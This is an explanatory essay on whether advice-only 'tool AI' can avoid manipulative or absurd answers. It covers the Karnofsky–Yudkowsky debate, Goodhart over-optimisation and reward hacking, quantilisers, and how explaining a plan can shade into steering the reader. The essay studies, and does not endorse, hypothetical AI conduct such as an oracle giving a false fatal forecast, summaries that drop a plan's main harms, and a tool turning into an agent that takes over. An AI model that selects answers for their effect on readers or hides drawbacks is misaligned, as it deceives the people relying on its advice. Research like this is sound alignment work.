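# Whether AI systems that only give advice can avoid manipulative or absurd answers

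## What a tool-only AI is, and why it was expected not to manipulate

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that calculates which option scores best on some measure and shows the result to a person, without acting on it. The proposal is part of a debate about how people could use machines far more capable than themselves without losing control of them. Its supporters hope that humans will make every decision, and that a system that only calculates and reports will have no reason to trick the people who read its reports.

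Holden Karnofsky brought the term into use in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity that worked on how to give a superhuman machine goals compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions because of the results it expects from them. The essay became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong, the forum where he posted it, according to the site's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

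### The Google Maps argument

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. As he understood the program, it considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and draws the best-scoring route on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to see another, or ignore the advice. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the program's behaviour, but one can do that for any set of actions, and no such function drives the program. He argued that it therefore has "no reason to try to 'trick' me". He thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. For example, Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, behaved as an agent on the show but could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

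He then put the contrast as two short programs. Both begin with the same calculation: given a fixed data set $D$, find the action that would make some parameter $P$ as large as possible. In symbols,

$$\hat{A} = \arg\max_{A} \; P(A; D),$$

where $P(A; D)$ is the value the program predicts for $P$ if someone carries out action $A$. The agent then executes $\hat{A}$. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user: what $\hat{A}$ is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well. The parameter $P$ is an example of an objective, the quantity by which a system ranks candidate answers (or by which a training process ranks candidate systems).

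The case for expecting a tool to be honest starts with Karnofsky's claim that, in most or all modern software, programmers can separate the scoring of actions from their execution. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general has this structure, since a thinker has to consider and score options before acting on any. Where the separation exists, a programmer can replace the instruction to execute an action with an instruction to display it.

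The next claim is that none of the remaining instructions is to make $P$ large. The program calculates which action would maximise $P$, and the calculation ends once it has found the answer, whatever happens to $P$ in the world afterwards. Summarising the calculation is a separate step that does not maximise anything. Karnofsky concluded that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error, and that there is no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. A deceptive summary would need something that favoured it over an honest one, and a routine that prints whatever the calculation returned does not compare summaries.

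How much this establishes depends on exactly what the program searches through. Katja Grace drew the line well in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), one of her posts for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She used the field's stock example of a pointless goal, the production of paperclips, and compared a tool that searches for a plan with a tool that searches for a string of words to show the user:

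$$\max_{A} \; E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{someone carries out } A] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{m} \; E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{the user reads } m].$$

A search over plans ranks each plan by how many paperclips it would yield if someone followed it. A plan that no one would ever follow therefore still beats an attractive plan that yields fewer paperclips, and being persuasive doesn't raise a plan's score. A search over messages ranks each message by how many paperclips result from sending it. That number depends on what the user decides after reading the message, so a message scores higher if it persuades the user. Karnofsky's argument holds for the search over plans. Grace added that a user might still fail to notice something perverse in a plan, though at least nobody and nothing would have designed the plan to hide it.

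Critics also objected to Karnofsky that a system may need more data to score options well, and that gathering data is itself an action, possibly a dangerous one. He replied that a tool takes $D$ as given, perhaps with a small set of safe, predetermined queries added. If more data would help, the tool displays what it suggests collecting, how and why, and a person decides. He allowed that people might later drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. His reply answers the objection as stated, because it puts data collection under the same rule as any other action. But it also makes the pure tool a starting point, because the program does a little more on its own with each review step that people drop.

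### How useful, and how likely

Karnofsky thought an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (he meant a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way), could be "extraordinarily useful" in tool mode while being far safer than the same machine acting as an agent. It could even help with the Singularity Institute's own problem. Researchers who had written down a candidate set of goals for an agent could first give those goals to a tool, read the plans that scored best against them, and find the mistakes before any agent ran on them. He expected a tool this powerful to be helpful enough to make earlier theoretical work on the subject moot.

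He also held that the tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all software to date could run as a tool and usually did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disputed that claim about existing software in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that computers reallocate their memory without asking anyone, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, factory robots move without suggesting each movement to a human first, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate the share of software that makes suggestions because that is the software they see. His examples are good and weaken the forecast, but they don't affect the argument about trickery, since a rare kind of program could be just as honest as a common one.

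Karnofsky later gave up a related belief. Writing in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he ran, he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern about the risks, and that the tool–agent distinction was a good candidate for such a reason. He changed his mind after getting to know the field, but the argument about displays does not depend on his guess about the experts. Eric Drexler also defended the default picture. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents advanced AI as a collection of task-focused services and holds that this picture fits the way software engineers already work. Karnofsky called a program a tool based on whether it executes anything. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, uses the word more loosely, for systems that people can guarantee to keep under meaningful human control, including some that are quite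 general and powerful.

### Tools and oracles

An older proposal, the Oracle AI, sounds almost identical to a tool AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts the system's output but not how the system produces it. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Grace summarised it in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle might likewise be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent whose only permitted act is to answer. Bostrom distinguished oracles from "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended aims on their own. He defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

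"Oracle" describes a machine's output channel and "tool" describes what lies behind it, so a single machine could be both. In 2011 Karnofsky called his imagined system a form of oracle. A year later he rejected the label, because the discussions of oracles he had come across described two different machines. One was a hostile agent with an explicit utility function, which its owners had to keep in a box by force. The other was an agent with a utility function so well made that it "wished" to answer helpfully, and he thought that function would probably be as hard to write as a fully benevolent one. Unlike either machine, his tool had no goal for its answers to serve, so nobody needed to confine it or make it want to help. His reading of the literature was fair, since Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, also notes that writers often assume oracles are boxed.

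A reader of Stuart Armstrong's reply to Karnofsky, *Tools versus agents* (2012), distinguished tools from agents by what they stand to gain. An oracle that is an agent gains from something that outlasts the question, such as answering questions well in general. A tool applies its score only to the current question and has nothing more to gain once it has displayed the result. If a designer rewards an oracle for its lifetime total of correct answers, the oracle could raise that total by giving an answer today that leads its users to ask easier questions tomorrow. A tool that scores routes from one town to another does not include future questions in its score.

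### Manipulative and degenerate answers

The dispute concerns two kinds of bad answer, manipulative and absurd. An answer is manipulative if it is selected for its effect on the reader's beliefs or choices, and it achieves that effect by bypassing the reader's judgement. For example, a hotel-booking site might test two hundred wordings for the same room, with software that keeps whichever brings in the most bookings. The winner could be "only one left", which the site would then show even on days when forty rooms are free. No one at the company need have intended to deceive anyone, and the software needs no concept of panic, because it selects the wording only by counting bookings.

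A degenerate output is an answer that scores well on the stated objective but is absurd, useless or harmful given what the person meant. For example, someone might ask a household budgeting program for the plan that cuts their electricity bill the most, and the program might recommend disconnecting the supply, because no plan can beat a bill of zero. Nothing about the recommendation is hidden, so the user can see the problem, add a condition that the power must stay on, and ask again.

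Neither definition mentions intent, because these answers are bad in how they were selected, and a process with no purpose of its own can still select answers by their effects or by a badly worded score. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might give degenerate answers. It could "misinterpret" a question, score the options poorly and rank the wrong one first, and the user would have to notice and adjust the settings. But he saw no reason to expect manipulative answers, because he thought the tool had no motivations.

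The booking site shows that a lack of motivation is not enough to rule out manipulation, since the site's software has no motivation either. Karnofsky's route planner doesn't manipulate its user because no part of the planner, or of the process by which its makers built and tuned it, ranks displays by how people react to them. His two-step program meets that condition as he wrote it. Determining whether a real system meets it would require checking each of the system's parts.

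### Four parts that nobody had specified

Karnofsky had sketched those parts a year before the essay, in a phone call and a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. The published record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, contains a few lines of pseudocode for what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed data set, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if it is the best so far. It then passes the best action to a report function, which breaks the action into pieces and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to surpass what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function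 worried him.

Tallinn named the prediction function. He had earlier raised the possibility that a machine might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check an answer, and he asked what would stop a powerful predictor from doing something similar when a user gave it a very hard problem. Karnofsky answered that any program that compares actions must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He saw a prediction as the output of a formula applied to digital data, and did not see why making one would involve interfering in the world. Tallinn thought this made the function "a rug" that hid every open problem. He added that a system may have implicit goals, and gave the example of an oracle that maximises the probability that its answer is true. Such an oracle could pursue that goal by changing the facts to match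 its answer.

Tallinn observed that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to the predictor, such as a loop that repeatedly queries it for which internet packets would minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension would probably be easy, and that his system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a human using it to take control of the world than about the loop. He defended only the narrower claim that the program on its own would do nothing except think and report. By late June Tallinn put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would be of this kind, have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and never be used to build an AGI of another kind. Karnofsky was far more confident. Neither had anything to measure, and Karnofsky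 put most of the gap down to differing intuitions. Tallinn saw little value in analysing it further, since their disagreement over how probable such a machine was already explained why they valued the institute's work so differently.

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply went through the same pseudocode and found four components in it that he called "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had yet said how they work:

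- a component that understands what the user wants;
- a model of the world that yields the consequences of actions;
- a planner that finds good actions without examining every possible one;
- a function that explains the result to the user.

The planner is easy to overlook because the pseudocode loops over all actions. No real program can do that, including Google Maps. A programmer would use a search method that skips most routes, and the faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. The details of the method determine which of the good-enough routes it returns. For harder problems, Yudkowsky expected the answer to depend on both the objective and the kinds of solutions the search method could easily generate. He also argued that any precise specification of a good explanation for the explaining function would bring the user's reactions back into the calculation.

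His list shows that Karnofsky's argument is about an outline of a tool. Once somebody builds the tool, someone has to check again that each component meets the condition that protects the user. The list does not show that a tool would manipulate anyone.

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky tried to meet the demand for precision. He took AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal learning agent, and proposed a program that computes AIXI's best policy, prints it in readable form, and answers questions about its effects, but has no procedure for carrying it out. The printing and the answering would each use "some fixed algorithm" not driven by a utility function. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program, and repeat until the policies looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's internal models may represent the world in any form, so its equation can score only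 the signals AIXI receives, not the state of the outside world. He added that AIXI's plans are only output signals, with nothing readable to print.

Karnofsky did not defend AIXI, but replied that ordinary software keeps overcoming difficulties of this type. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map lets him see what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good interfaces for doing so. They disagree here about an empirical question, whether fixed and readable displays will remain available as the calculations behind them grow stranger. If they will, the 2012 argument also applies to much stronger systems.

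### The path of an answer

Karnofsky described Google Maps as a tool that displays a route and does nothing further. A commenter on Grace's post about tools imagined a later version that does more. It would give drivers different routes to spread out traffic, use stored data about each driver's habits, and improve itself by tracking which routes people take.

To build such a service, somebody first chooses an objective, perhaps total travel time, and may leave out things that drivers care about. A search then finds routes that score well on that objective, including by exploiting whatever it leaves out. A report step turns the result into a line on a map and an arrival time, which determines what the driver sees. The driver may judge the suggestion but more likely just follows it. Thousands of others do the same, and their response to the prediction changes the traffic that the service had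 predicted. The record of what they did then goes back into the service as feedback and shapes the next day's routes. The commenter guessed that the service might learn from that record to send people past places where they like to stop, or along roads with more accidents, if a driver who never arrives does not count against the route.

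## Why searching for the highest score can return absurd answers

An advisory system can arrive at an absurd answer even if it has no power to act and no one has read its output. Suppose a program scores a thousand candidate plans and returns the one with the highest score. Each score is an estimate, and some are too high. The winning plan usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the program has overrated it. Its score therefore tends to exceed its value, even if the program's errors average zero across all the plans.

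Researchers call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The measure is a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want. In the severe case, called over-optimisation, further search raises the proxy but lowers the real value.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose a candidate's score is $S = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the scoring error. Suppose also that $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$.

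To find how much of that is real, one can use a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero, it reduces to

$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here the variances are equal, so half the top score, about 2.3, reflects the plan's true value. The average candidate has a true value of 0 and the best of the thousand has a true value of about 3.2, so the program has found a good plan but scored it at twice its true value. If the errors were twice as large, the top score would be about 7.2, and the plan's true value would be only a fifth of that, about 1.4.

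That is disappointing but not absurd, and in this model searching harder always helps, because normal distributions thin out very fast. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, fewer than 1% of the draws that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean lie at least five above it. An enormous error is so improbable that a very high score most likely combines a fairly large error with a fairly large true value.

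### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose the true values are still normal but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. About one candidate in 200 then has an error above 10, which would almost never happen with normal errors. The winner's average true value is roughly as follows:

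| Candidates searched | Real value, normal errors | Real value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best of a million candidates typically scores above 800, and nearly all of that score is error. A short search improved the selected answer somewhat, but that improvement disappeared when the search continued for longer.

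Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They modelled search as keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V],$$

so the hardest possible search does no better than picking at random. They also proved the reassuring converse. If the error is independent of the value and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and if true value has no upper limit, then harder search yields as much real value as one likes.

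Both theorems assume independence, which is the weakest part of the model. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that a proxy usually tracks value in the familiar cases that led people to choose it, but stops tracking it elsewhere. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people, but not in a world with more mannequins than people. The article also notes that without independence, the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than a random one, even if the scorer has no bias on average.

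### Where the error comes from

In a working system the error has several sources, and they need different repairs.

The objective may leave out something people care about. Suppose a health service asks a program where to station two ambulances to minimize the average response time. The town accounts for 95% of the calls and a remote valley for 5%. With one ambulance in each place, callers wait 8 minutes in the town and 10 in the valley, for an average of 8.1. With both in the town, they wait 6 minutes in the town and 40 in the valley, for an average of 7.7. The program therefore recommends leaving the valley without an ambulance. Better data would not help, because the program has predicted every journey time correctly, so somebody has to add a limit on the longest wait.

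Even when the objective is right, the model that scores the options may be wrong. Suppose a farmer asks a program how much fertiliser would give the largest wheat harvest. The program has data only from fields that received up to 150 kilograms per hectare, where each extra kilogram added about 20 kilograms of grain, and it assumes the same gain at higher doses. It therefore recommends the largest dose on its list, 1,000 kilograms per hectare, which would ruin the crop. The farmer does want the largest harvest, but the search chose a dose far outside the tested range, where the model's predictions are worst. Data on high doses would fix this, as would limiting the search to the tested range.

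The question may also have several readings. A county engineer asks which road is the most dangerous, intending to spend the year's safety budget there. The main road had 40 crashes in 20 million trips, and a farm lane had one crash in 2,000. Per trip, the lane is 250 times as dangerous, so the program recommends rebuilding it, even though almost nobody uses it. The calculation is correct, but the program could have avoided the bad recommendation by asking whether the engineer meant crashes per trip or total crashes.

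These categories overlap. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The highest-scoring answer leads to the patient's death, which removes the disease at no cost. One could say that the objective omitted survival, or that the question had a second, literal reading.

### Siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong considers what happens when a search covers every possible candidate. He first imagines a hostile superintelligence that can only choose which designs for a future world to show human inspectors. It would show them a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering at a level of detail no inspector will reach. Armstrong then argues that the same danger exists without the superintelligence, because if a siren world is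 possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it even though no one designed it.

He conceded that good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, because hiding misery takes extra machinery. But he thought a search would also favor what he called marketing worlds, which outscore good worlds because all their resources go into passing the inspection rather than being good. For example, a world of puppets that constantly display happiness would outscore a world of happy people who go about their business. Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem, because the search then selects whatever passes all of them. The result is manipulative as well as absurd, because the score is an inspector's reaction.

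One commenter objected that nobody could search through entire simulated futures. Armstrong replied that people may well ask a machine to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at them, and approve or reject the choice. The objection rules out the literal scenario, but the argument about passing an inspection applies equally to business plans.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a theorem about a similar worry. They compared a robot that acts on an untrained network with a highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. The untrained robot just falls over, while the capable one changes the world in ways people would probably hate. An imperfect proxy lies between an arbitrary reward and the true one, and the theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before maximising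 it is safe. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unattainable. They argue that this is impractically large for a realistic task. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to infer the values of others, except perhaps close neighbours, and human preferences are surely more regular than that. The theorem also concerns a policy that somebody carries out, whereas a tool that only displays the highest-scoring plan causes no catastrophe until people follow it.

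### What researchers have measured

Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In 2022 Gao and his co-authors could not afford to ask people about every answer, so they used one large reward model as a "gold" stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They sampled $n$ answers from a language model, picked the best according to a small scorer, and checked it with the gold one. The gold score rose and then fell, following

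$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The quantity $d^2$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer, and the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then fit the results of a search of 60,000. They noted that independent normal errors cannot make the curve fall, so that simple model had to be wrong in some way.

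Heavy tails are one possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the scores that open-source reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. On text written by a language model, the scores looked roughly normal. That suggests dependence between value and error is the more likely cause, although they examined different scorers. Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

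*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same effect using test questions with known answers, where the true value of an answer was whether it was right. The study sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and used a reward model to choose the one with the highest score. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so after the extra searching the highest-scoring answer was almost always wrong.

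*Better Call Reward* (2026), which has the result closest to an adviser's work, followed a legal reasoning model as it was trained against a proxy reward. At three early checkpoints, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

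A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports an analysis in which a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-$n$. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that best-of-$n$ is optimal if the scorer ranks every pair of answers correctly. The search itself is therefore harmless, and the result depends on how accurately the scorer ranks the unusual answers that a long search turns up.

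### Showing several options

Karnofsky's tool would display other high-scoring actions along with the top one. This helps a lot if the errors in the scores are normally distributed. The ten highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then have an average true value of about 1.9. A reader who could judge those ten perfectly would pick one with a true value of about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring candidate and 3.2 for the best of all 1,000.

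With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, the same reader would get only about 1.8, hardly better than the 1.5 from reading ten candidates drawn at random. The whole list then consists of mistakes. In Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a superintelligent tool asked to prevent human suffering returns a long list of ways to kill everyone, including plague, nuclear weapons and nanobots, then a long list of ways to lobotomise everyone. The good plans may never appear. Armstrong still thought such a list useful, since people who read it would know to revise the objective and ask again. This method takes up the reader's time and works only as well as the reader can judge the answers.

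### Searching less

In the heavy-tailed column above, stopping at ten candidates gives seven times the true value of stopping at 1,000. But if the errors are normally distributed, stopping at ten gives up more than half of the available value. A user who cannot observe true values doesn't know which column applies.

Armstrong's own remedies were of this kind. One was to choose at random among all the acceptable worlds, and another, suggested by a commenter, was to take the first acceptable one. Suppose one plan in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren. A search through ten million plans should then find about ten acceptable ones, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a siren. But nobody knows the real fractions. Armstrong also suggested searching only the combinations of a few real decisions, since 25 yes-or-no choices give just 33 million futures, which differ in ways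 that matter.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer something closer to a stopping rule. If a scorer has learned from $M$ comparisons and the search may shift the answers by a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average real gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true values and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more searching can't raise this ceiling, and it may do harm. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with searches of up to 8,192 answers and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold scorer, fitted the predicted dependence on data closely. Unfortunately the dependence is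 weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

Marklund and his co-authors proved a more modest result in favour of limited search. Under a mild condition, however little information about people's preferences a proxy is allowed to carry, optimising some proxy with some degree of restraint is better than not optimising at all. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that degree.

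A designer can mark down answers that look unusual instead of stopping early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) shows that a family of such penalties amounts to choosing the answer that does best under the worst error the scorer might plausibly have made. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on ordinary answers, and treated a bad prediction as a sign that an answer was strange. With 512 answers to choose from, subtracting a penalty for strangeness from the score raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the reasoning puzzles, the penalized score reached only 11.0%, while ignoring the scorer and picking the least strange answer reached 22.1%, so using the scorer lowered accuracy there. A strangeness penalty may also reject brilliant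 answers, since they can look strange too.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that comes with a guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Call the trusted distribution $D$ and the quantiliser's distribution $Q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Multiplying by any harm $c(a) \ge 0$ and adding up over all actions gives

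$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% of answers therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, no matter which harms the objective leaves out.

Suppose a firm's consultants are equally likely to propose any of 10,000 plans. The plans' true values and scoring errors are standard normal, as before. One plan also carries a harm of 100 that the score omits, and that plan happens to have the highest score.

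| Choose from | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Top plan only | 100% | 100 | 2.7 | −97 |

The top 10% does best here. If the harmful plan did not exist, the same caution would lose the firm more than half of the 2.7 it could have had from the top plan. The best $q$ depends on how large the harm is, and by assumption nobody has noticed that harm.

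A short search gives nearly the same protection. If a system draws ten plans and picks the best, a plan can win only if it is drawn, so no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. The average benefit is 1.1, compared with 1.24 for the previous method, which fits Taylor's proof that no other method beats the previous one under the same limit on harm. The protection from both methods depends on a trustworthy source of candidates.

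The guarantee has other gaps. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly when used repeatedly. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also fails if what the score omits can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. In that case, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee, because a trusted distribution may look harmless only because rare hidden benefits offset rare hidden harms, and a quantiliser might keep the harms and drop the benefits.

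Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately poor proxies. In one task the program had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning the robot forward. The program that maximised the proxy made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantiliser using the top 1% did much better at hopping than a program that imitated the human demonstrations, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

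Nobody has settled how to build a quantiliser at scale, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. One approximation is to sample many answers from an existing language model and pick one at random from the highest-scoring tenth. This makes sense only if people already trust the model's ordinary answers.

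## How explaining a plan to a person can turn into steering that person

After a search finds a plan, the system still has to show it to someone. Holden Karnofsky's tool does this in its second step, where it summarises the calculation instead of carrying out the result. A road route is easy to show because it is a list of roads that can be drawn on a map, and the same drawing routine works for every journey.

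Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives two harder cases. In the first, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position the program has scored. In the second, a system outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the protein it encodes will cure cancer. Nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would even fold as predicted.

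A complete record of the chess calculation exists, but it is too long for any player to read, so the system has to select what to show. There are about $10^{83}$ ways to pick ten lines of play from a billion, and some selections would give the player a much fairer picture than others. The system can pick by a fixed rule that ignores the reader, as Karnofsky proposed, or it can compare possible explanations and keep the best, which requires someone to define "best".

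### Four ways to rank explanations

Accuracy seems the natural criterion for choosing an explanation. Yudkowsky described how a program could apply it. The program would model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and pick the explanation that gives the closest match.

Explaining a plan is difficult because some beliefs matter more than others. In a comment replying to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that music is valuable might leave the loss out of its list of the plan's effects. A list of every effect would never end, so a user who asks about a plan's effects is asking about the ones they care about. If the program scored explanations only by how many of the user's beliefs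 they corrected, it would rank one that corrects forty beliefs about delivery dates above one that corrects a single belief about liver damage.

A program can also make a statement accurate by influencing what the reader does next. In an example Yudkowsky took from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on LessWrong, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no way, that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide. The patient does die soon, so checking the forecast against the outcome would not expose the lie that the death was unavoidable.

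The example works only if the program ranks answers by what the patient does after reading them. A program that ranked treatments by price and cure rate might still return something absurd, but adding a frightening forecast would not raise a treatment's rank.

If the builders instead rank explanations by how well things turn out, the program will choose a false statement whenever it leads the reader to a better result by the program's own measure. If an illness carries a 1% risk of death, and more people accept the vaccine when they read 30%, the program will print 30%. Some people might accept this if they trusted the program's measure of a good result, but they read the explanation partly to find out whether that measure is right. If it is wrong, ranking explanations this way selects the one most likely to persuade them to go along with the mistake.

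The reader's satisfaction is easier to measure. Yudkowsky thought that ranking explanations by the user's happiness would push a program toward convincing the user to take drugs. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* considers a more careful measure, which counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how a programmer defines agreement, the top plan could be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans". Another high-scoring plan would turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree.

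Yudkowsky expected users to ask for understandable plans after the first dozen answers they had to take on faith. But an explanation may be easy to follow because it leaves out the difficult part. "The bridge is safe because the steel is strong" is easier to understand than an account of how cracks spread through welded joints. Requiring the plan itself to be understandable, by searching only for plans whose workings fit on a page, helps more. The explanation then has less to leave out, but the system must give up every plan that works for complicated reasons, probably including many of Deep Blue's best moves.

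### How a summary loses the main drawback

Armstrong pointed out that a superintelligent tool's most efficient plan would be a series of small steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and sending an email to a politician, rather than an explicit instruction to "kill all humans". None of these steps looks alarming, so the reader depends on a summary to learn where they lead. He concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem", because the tool's safety depends on the criteria for a good summary, much as an agent's safety depends on its goals.

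He considered defining a good summary without reference to anyone's reaction. If the definition misses something, such as the importance of human autonomy, he expected the program to suppress it ruthlessly. A length limit is enough to cause this. Suppose a program has 100 words to summarise a flood-defence plan and earns a point for each correct statement about cost, timing or flood risk. The plan also requires 300 families to move. A sentence about the families earns no points and takes up space, so the highest-scoring summary omits it. The program doesn't need to predict that the sentence would upset the reader. If the score also rewarded approval, the program would have a second reason to omit it.

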